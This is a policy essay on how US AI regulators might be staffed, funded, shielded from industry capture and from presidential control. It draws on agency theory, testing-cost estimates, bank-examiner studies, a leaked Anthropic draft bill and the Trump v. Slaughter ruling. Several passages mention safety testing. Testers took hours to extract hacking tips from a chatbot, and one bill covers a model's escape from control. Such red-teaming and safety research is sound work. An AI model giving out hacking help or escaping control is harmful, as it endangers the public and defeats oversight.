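Suppose a rail safety agency sets up a unit of five AI specialists to advise its inspectors. The inspectors make the decisions, and the next head of the agency might close the unit. The model predicts that few of the five would make the effort to learn how railways work, and that those who stayed would not become much more useful. A small unit inside a large department could avoid this if a statute gave it its own decisions to make and made it hard to abolish. A dedicated regulator could more easily offer its staff both a career and the freedom to make decisions, but it would attract people with strong opinions about AI, perhaps including those who fear it most. Congress would have to accept that they would have some influence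 on policy.

Gailmard and Patty's model fits AI imperfectly. It covers only knowledge that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves, because the labour market already rewards other skills. Someone who learns to break through an AI model's safeguards can take that skill to a developer. An AI agency may therefore find it easier to get people to learn than to keep them afterwards. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), who also model slackers and zealots, find that agencies need quite different personnel policies when private employers value what agency staff know. But some of an AI regulator's knowledge would still be specific to the job, such as how to turn a worrying test result into an order that a court will uphold.

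### Why agencies neglect some of their duties

Even an agency with good staff may not assign them to work on AI. Almost every federal agency has several goals. The National Park Service, for example, has to protect the parks and also provide for visitors who may damage them. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) argues that agencies do worst at goals that are hard to measure and interfere with more easily measured ones.

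This can happen even if an agency's leaders share Congress's aims and no industry has captured them, because Congress rewards or punishes what it can see. The Atomic Energy Commission tended to put new reactors ahead of safety research, which fits the theory closely. Agencies could try to find better measures of the neglected goal, but Biber thinks habit and their staff's professional outlook often stop them.

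On this theory, sector regulators are likely to learn about AI where it helps with their existing work and to neglect most of the rest. A bank examiner who understands models will be better at finding unsound loans, which is already the examiner's job. Checking whether one of those models could help someone attack a power grid would only take time away from that job. A central body would have a similar problem. If Congress judged it by how well it prevented cyberattacks, the body might put off investigating a model that misread payslips.

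Biber considers several remedies. Congress can split an agency, though its duties are often too closely connected for that. It can also give a second agency the power to comment on the first agency's decisions or, more forcefully, to block them. Federal agencies whose projects might harm endangered species, for instance, must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. A stronger power is more likely to change decisions, but it also takes more time and leads to more litigation. A fairly mild version for AI would require the OCC to answer a central body's warnings in writing, as the FAA must answer the National Transportation Safety Board.

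### Knowledge of models and knowledge of sectors

"AI expertise" covers different kinds of knowledge, and most regulatory tasks need more of one than another.

| Task | Knowledge of models | Knowledge of the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether users can bypass a model's safeguards | Essential | Little |
| Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon | Essential | Little about any regulated industry, but a lot about biology |
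| Deciding how many wrong loan refusals are acceptable | Little | Essential |
| Checking whether a rejection letter gives the real reasons | Essential | Essential, especially lending law |
| Finding out why a note-taking tool left out a drug allergy | Essential | Essential, including how the hospital set up the tool |

The top row describes work that a central team can do well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They passed the results to the company so it could fix the problem, and no bank or hospital regulator would have needed to take part.

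The last two rows are harder. A model specialist can measure how often a model drops details from a long conversation, but a doctor knows which missing details could kill someone. If they work in different agencies, each needs to know enough about the other's field to ask useful questions.

Knowledge of models also goes out of date faster. Developers replace their models within months, while the principles of sound lending change slowly. An agency that hires a model specialist therefore has to keep that person's knowledge current, which is difficult if the specialist has few colleagues and no regular access to new models.

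### Twelve testing teams or one

A rough calculation shows when it is cheaper to put the testers together. The inputs are illustrative. For scale, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that testing existing models takes millions of dollars of computing a year, and that a federally funded software institute with about 700 staff costs about $130 million a year, or $186,000 per person. AI specialists cost more, so suppose each costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads.

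Suppose also that testing frontier models competently takes a team of 15 people and $3 million of computing a year. Twelve agencies could each keep such a team, or one central team of 60 could have $10 million of computing a year, with three liaison officers in each agency to pass on questions and explain the answers.

| | People | Staff cost | Computing | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve agency teams | 180 | $54.0 million | $36 million | $90.0 million |
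| One central team | 60 | $18.0 million | $10 million | $28.0 million |
| Liaison officers | 36 | $10.8 million | – | $10.8 million |
| Central team with liaison officers | 96 | $28.8 million | $10 million | $38.8 million |

The central arrangement saves $51.2 million a year. Further coordination costs, such as meetings, duplicated paperwork and disputes, would cancel the saving only if they reached about $4.3 million per agency, enough to pay for 14 more people in each. With *n* agencies, separate teams cost $7.5 million × *n* and the central arrangement costs $28 million + $0.9 million × *n*, so the central arrangement is cheaper only with five or more agencies.

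The result depends heavily on assuming that every agency needs to test the underlying model. If each only had to check the products used in its own sector, it might manage with five people and $500,000 of computing. Twelve such teams would cost $24 million, less than the central arrangement, but they would probably miss dangers that come from the model itself.

The calculation also leaves out delay. If a hospital waited three months for an answer because a cyber test came first, the delay would harm patients, and that harm would not appear in any agency's budget.

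### What the American and British bodies have

The United States already has a central team, CAISI, now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total funding that year at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan spread over two years.

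Transformer says that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money as its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, but counts only $10 million of CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute has about 100 employees, so CAISI probably has around 30.

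CAISI therefore spends about $500,000 per person, the same as the agency teams in the calculation. The British institute spends considerably more. An American team on the British scale, with liaison officers, would cost at least as much as the twelve small teams, so the case for it would rest on better work rather than savings. But the twelve teams are hardly realistic either, because each would need half of what CAISI has now, and Congress is unlikely to fund twelve of them.

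The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. By the illustrative calculation, $20 million is less than the central team would cost, and $100 million would fund something like the British institute.

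Pay is another obstacle. Most federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew that amendment too. The British institute has advertised packages of up to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. That is high for the civil service but far below what leading developers pay.

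Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work, as zealots do in the model. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer reports that many people consider its staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded laboratory run by an outside organisation, which could avoid the pay rules. The Federation expects the freedom to publish to attract researchers, but recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up.

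CAISI's staff have lately had little job security or influence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. That month CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export restrictions took it offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

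The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might give them more influence, and ABC News reports that some people think closer ties could bring CAISI more money. Officials so close to the president may also have less job security.

Congress could make CAISI more stable by establishing it in law. But Mollenkamp notes in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the Great American AI Act draft would end CAISI's authorities after three years. By Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, that limit would give new recruits less reason to develop expertise that is useful only at CAISI.

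Like the British institute, CAISI depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, but mention none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though it may have reported problems that the companies didn't publish. Neither body can give orders to developers, so the difference seems to be due more to money and staff than to legal powers.

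### AI skills in the sector agencies

There is much less evidence about the sector agencies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in May 2025 that the credit union regulator had only limited guidance on managing model risks and no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. In July 2025 it reported that officials at several agencies were struggling to find the technical resources and money to use generative AI themselves. Neither report included the most useful figure, the number of people in each agency who could test a model.

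The FDA shows that a sector regulator can develop AI expertise. By 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, though most were task-specific tools, such as software that reads scans. But an agency can easily lose such expertise. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many federal employees who were still on probation, including FDA staff who reviewed AI devices, and the agency asked some of them back within days. Specialists in a new technology are often recent hires, who tend to have the least job protection.

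### Whether lending staff would solve the problem

A central body that only tested models would know little about hospitals or banks. It could partly make up for this by borrowing sector experts and lending out its own model experts.

The law already lets one federal agency pay another for its employees' time, and agencies often lend staff for a few months or a year. An OCC bank examiner who spent a year at CAISI could help design tests with realistic payslips, and would return knowing what to ask a developer. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who recommended frequent staff exchanges between federally funded laboratories and the agencies that sponsor them.

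The British institute has senior links of this kind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. But these links are mostly with the prime minister's office and the security agencies, so they are weak evidence that lending would work for a hospital regulator.

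Lending would also deprive the OCC of a good examiner for a year, and much of the benefit would go to other agencies. Biber's theory suggests that the OCC would lend too few people, or not its best, unless Congress paid for replacements and asked how many it had sent. The borrowed examiner might also hesitate to criticise the agency that will decide on their next promotion.

A central pool of experts for agencies to borrow can also disappear quickly. The US government had one called 18F, whose technologists worked on other agencies' projects for a fee, until the Trump administration closed it in March 2025.

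Loans of model specialists from the central team work better alongside permanent liaison officers than in place of them. A specialist who spent three years at the FDA would learn a lot about hospitals but fall behind on models, so loans should probably last about a year. Liaison officers could stay much longer because they would not have to test the latest model themselves. They would need to know whom to ask and whether an answer made sense for a hospital.

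## Capture by industry and control by the president

Even an agency with excellent staff can suffer regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. The Federalist Society essay warns that an AI agency would be captured, but sector regulators can be captured too. Scholars have given several explanations of how capture happens, and these suggest different remedies.

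### How companies come to steer a regulator

The best-known explanation of capture is that companies have more reason to lobby than individual households do. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and earns five companies $200 million each. Any of the companies could pay for a large team of lobbyists, but no household would spend an afternoon fighting over $10. According to ProMarket (2021), the economist George Stigler took this idea from Mancur Olson and applied it to regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

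Some of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were generally higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains, a difference that concern about damage to roads can hardly explain.

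Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts more companies to share it. Some fear that licences for AI models would likewise protect today's leading developers, which could happen even if nobody lobbied for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Sam Peltzman's point that useful safety rules can also reduce competition, because large companies can afford drug trials or bank paperwork more easily than small ones. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Capture in AI may therefore be more likely to produce weak rules than rules that keep out competitors.

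A regulator can also depend too heavily on what companies tell it. Wagner (2010) points out in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that nothing in administrative law limits how much material people may send an agency. An agency that ignores a serious comment may lose in court, so a company has good reason to send too much, and eventually only well-funded insiders can follow the argument.

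*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollutants. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the agency had 170 times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups before it published its proposals. Industry then sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Of the changes the agency made before issuing the final rules, 83 percent weakened the rules. Some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes, since factory owners know their factories. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of industry's access to the agency than of whether the agency was wrong to listen.

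AI developers could overwhelm a regulator in the same way, and could also withhold the one result that mattered. METR's investigators at OpenAI already had to rely on AI agents to get through the records.

A more familiar worry is that officials who hope to work for a developer have a reason to treat it leniently, and developers can offer several times a federal salary. The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter, because a company may want to hire the examiner who was hardest to fool. A ban on moving between government and industry would make it harder to staff an AI regulator, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer.

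Officials may favour an industry without expecting anything in return. In "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), the law professor James Kwak argues that they tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. He thinks this helps explain why American financial regulators trusted banks to manage their own risks before 2008. An AI regulator's staff might similarly adopt developers' views about which dangers matter. They could be strict about biological weapons but show little interest in a model that misreads payslips.

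### One industry or many

Jonathan Macey, also a law professor, argued in "Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies" (1992) that an agency is easier to capture if it oversees a single industry, because it hears mainly from that industry and its own importance depends on the industry doing well. When an agency oversees many industries, the companies it hears from want different things, so none of them can count on getting its way.

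A regulator overseeing roughly five frontier developers looks especially vulnerable to industry capture. Its staff would deal with the same few companies every week, and an order that drove one out of business would remove about a fifth of the agency's work.

However, these companies don't always agree. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang reportedly helped stall a plan much like the one Demis Hassabis had proposed. Other industries also have a stake. Wall Street firms, for example, have asked for protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Developers would probably have the most influence over an AI commission on matters where they agreed with one another and nobody else was paying attention, such as how much of an audit to publish.

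Macey's argument also counts against sector regulators, because the FAA and the OCC each oversee essentially one industry. Among existing agencies, it favours the FTC, which deals with most of the economy. Sector regulators do have one advantage, because a developer that wanted to influence the OCC would have to compete with banks, which might have to pay for a model's mistakes. Leaving AI to the sectors would therefore weaken the developers' influence, but each agency would still be open to influence from the industry it already oversees.

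### What would prove capture, and what prevents it

Almost any decision that helps a company can look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited "Preventing Regulatory Capture" (2014), think scholars have often accepted thin evidence. They expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give a defensible account of what the public interest required.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
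3. Show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as the companies wanted. But Newsom said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of computing thresholds. Someone who agreed with them could deny that the veto harmed the public.

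Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. The remedy depends on which kind has occurred. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose control of fares and routes did passengers little good. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the FAA and changed the rules on delegation.

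Rachel Barkow's "Insulating Agencies" (2010) examines which features help an agency resist capture. Lawyers had focused mostly on removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an agency's head only for stated causes. Barkow argues that other features can matter as much. They include where the agency gets its money, whether its officials may later work for the industry, whether other agencies can overrule it, whether states can also enforce the law, and whether it can publish facts that win public support. Members of the Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had removal protection and still kept new airlines out for decades.

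### When federal and state examiners took turns at the same banks

Regulators' leniency is hard to compare because they usually oversee different companies. If state examiners give banks better ratings than federal examiners do, their banks may simply be safer. Weak banks may also have chosen state supervision because they expected more lenient treatment. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided both problems in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

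A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law let the two take turns, so that a bank had one examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if it was small. The schedule determined which one examined a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare how federal and state examiners rated the same bank. They had about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

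Examiners rate a bank from 1, the best, to 5. Only banks with a 1 or a 2 took part in the rotation. Federal examiners gave ratings about 0.1 points worse on average, which was about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. The counts of rating changes make the difference easier to see:

| Change in a bank's rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
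| Downgrade to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrade | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners rely most on judgement. Banks responded to the tougher federal examiners by reporting more bad loans, lower profits and slightly more capital during federal turns, but their lending did not grow noticeably more slowly. Some figures began to change in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them.

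The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. Banks in the sample that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were also more likely to get into serious trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap went with a 40 percent higher likelihood of such trouble. These findings suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, although the federal examiners might still have been too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that leniency caused the trouble.

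State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap by about half. The gap was somewhat smaller in states that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners. Agarwal and colleagues also used online CVs to check how many examiners had moved to financial companies. If examiners were being lenient to get jobs, states with more such moves should have been more lenient, but they were stricter, perhaps because their examiners were more able. In a 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues had attributed some of the differences to capture, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption as the reason.

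The Conference of State Bank Supervisors disputed the 2012 version, arguing that state and federal examiners coordinate so closely that nobody can attribute a rating to just one of them (CSBS (2012)). If so, the true difference may be larger than the measured one, because cooperation would tend to bring the ratings together. The association's better point was that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. It also noted that the largest banks, which needed rescuing in 2008, were under federal supervision and had never been on the list of problem banks. Federal examiners may have been tough on small banks but not on large ones.

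Before the rotation, both supervisors could examine a bank in the same year. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks that started the rotation with similar national banks and savings institutions that did not, and found that ratings became about 0.08 points more favourable in the rotating group. They interpret this as laxer supervision. The problem was letting one supervisor's examination replace the other's, not having two supervisors. Congress could repeat that mistake with AI if it let the FDA accept a central body's test of a model instead of checking the medical product itself.

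The findings also show that regulators can be lenient without being captured. State examiners seem to have cared about local jobs, a respectable concern. A national AI regulator could feel the same pressure in a recession, when stopping a model might threaten a large share of the country's investment.

### What the evidence on AI shows so far

"How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, is an early study of capture in AI, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. They said companies gained influence by setting the agenda in 15 interviews, and mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine.

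These numbers reflect what experts had noticed or feared, not how often companies changed a policy. The interviews also took place before Congress was considering anything like the FRONTIER Act. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doesn't measure capture either, but it gives theoretical reasons to expect it in AI, such as the speed of innovation and how much companies know that regulators don't.

More concrete evidence appeared on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. The thresholds for deaths, injuries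 and damage were the same as in the July FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model. Developers could pay the evaluators who checked them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists several objections:

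- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.
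- The draft would override several state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

Hashim also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on companies' security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

The lack of licences for evaluators is surprising, given what Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has written with Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that companies buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and audits. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve oversight, but only if the government sets the results that private regulators must achieve.

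Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put earlier proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, though the standard for using it shouldn't be too high to meet in an emergency. He also said Anthropic would revise the text so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut down a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on December 7 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that the team had gone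 beyond its task.

Mowshowitz objects that courts can weigh costs and benefits for ordinary workplace dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so officials should block it before debating the case.

This episode is lobbying rather than capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not adopted the draft. It still suggests what a developer might try to get from a regulator. The draft would have made the government's strongest power hard to use, but it would have done little to keep out smaller competitors, which is the aim Stigler's theory might predict.

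Anthropic also had a reason for this beyond profit. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the draft reflects the company's fear of the government. After the supply-chain designation and the June export order, Anthropic might well want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve exception

Congress used to protect regulators from presidents, normally by creating commissions and limiting the president's power to remove their members. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office, so she sued.

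The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses it must answer to the president and be removable at will. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed removal protection for the FTC. Justice Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

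The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let her stay while her case continued. According to Paul Weiss, the majority found that she had probably not had a fair chance to respond to the evidence. The majority also held that Congress may protect the governors, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses designed to be free of presidential control.

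An AI commission could hardly claim a similar history. It would make rules for private companies and penalise those that broke them, which the Court treats as executive power. Sunstein proposes that the president promise to dismiss members only for cause, but this would be a weak substitute for legal protection, since a president could break the promise if the commission blocked a favoured company's model.

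Existing commissions are also less secure. The Congressional Research Service says that dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now appear to rest on "precarious legal footing". Among the sector regulators in the AI debate, the ruling matters most for the FTC, because the heads of the FDA and the FAA never had such protection. The Federal Reserve keeps its independence, including when it supervises a bank such as BNY. But the Court justified the exception by the need to keep politics out of monetary policy, which is not an obvious reason to protect a governor who is examining a bank's use of AI.

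*Slaughter* therefore removes one of the main advantages of a separate commission over an office in the Commerce Department. A commission would still have other advantages, such as having no duty to promote exports, but its policy could change more sharply with each election, as Gibson Dunn expects at other agencies.

The ruling may also change how companies seek influence, because a developer that failed to convince the commissioners could ask the president to replace them. Supporters of presidential control can answer that the president is accountable to voters and can dismiss commissioners whom an industry has captured. Both kinds of dismissal could happen, perhaps under different presidents.

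An AI accident investigator that could only find facts and make recommendations, like the National Transportation Safety Board, might still qualify for removal protection. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and such an investigator would have a better claim than a commission that issued orders. Its claim would be weaker if it could also force companies to hand over records, which it would probably need to do.

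### Safeguards that remain

Congress can still decide how a commission votes. If an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three for one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could do nothing without at least one other member. A deadlock would keep a safe model off the market if every release needed approval, as under the MONITOR Act, but would let a dangerous one go on sale if models could be released unless the commission blocked them. Congress could let three members issue a short emergency order but require four to extend it. A president could still paralyse the commission by leaving the other party's seats empty.

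Secure funding would help protect the commission from industry pressure in Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But Congress cut the Bureau's maximum funding by almost half in 2025. Secure funding also does little good if the president appoints a director who doesn't want to spend it. If AI companies paid for the commission, an option Sunstein leaves open, a fixed levy would be safer than a fee for each approval, because the fee would give the commission a financial reason to approve more models.

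How far the law can protect staff is less certain. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may limit the dismissal of civil servants or of officials appointed by department heads, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may affect both groups. If those limits survive, a president could replace the commissioners but could not easily replace the staff who tested a model.

Reporting duties may therefore be more dependable. Congress could require the commission to publish its staff's findings on each model, with secrets removed, and to explain in writing any decision to overrule them. It could also require a public record of meetings with developers. A president could still force a bad decision, but it would be harder to hide. CAISI had no such duty to publish its assessments when the administration stopped their publication in June.

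Court review protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer can challenge an order against its model, as Anthropic did successfully with the Pentagon's designation, though that took about six months. People who fear a model usually can't sue an agency for failing to block it. Courts often don't review even final rules, and they examined only 8 percent of the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollutants. A legal deadline would help somewhat, because a judge could order a commission that missed it to decide, though the judge couldn't dictate the decision.

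Barkow also counts state enforcement as a safeguard, and it doesn't depend on the president. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in even if the FTC's leaders opposed the case, and no president can dismiss him. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier models would remove some of that protection at a time when *Slaughter* has made federal regulators easier for a president to control.
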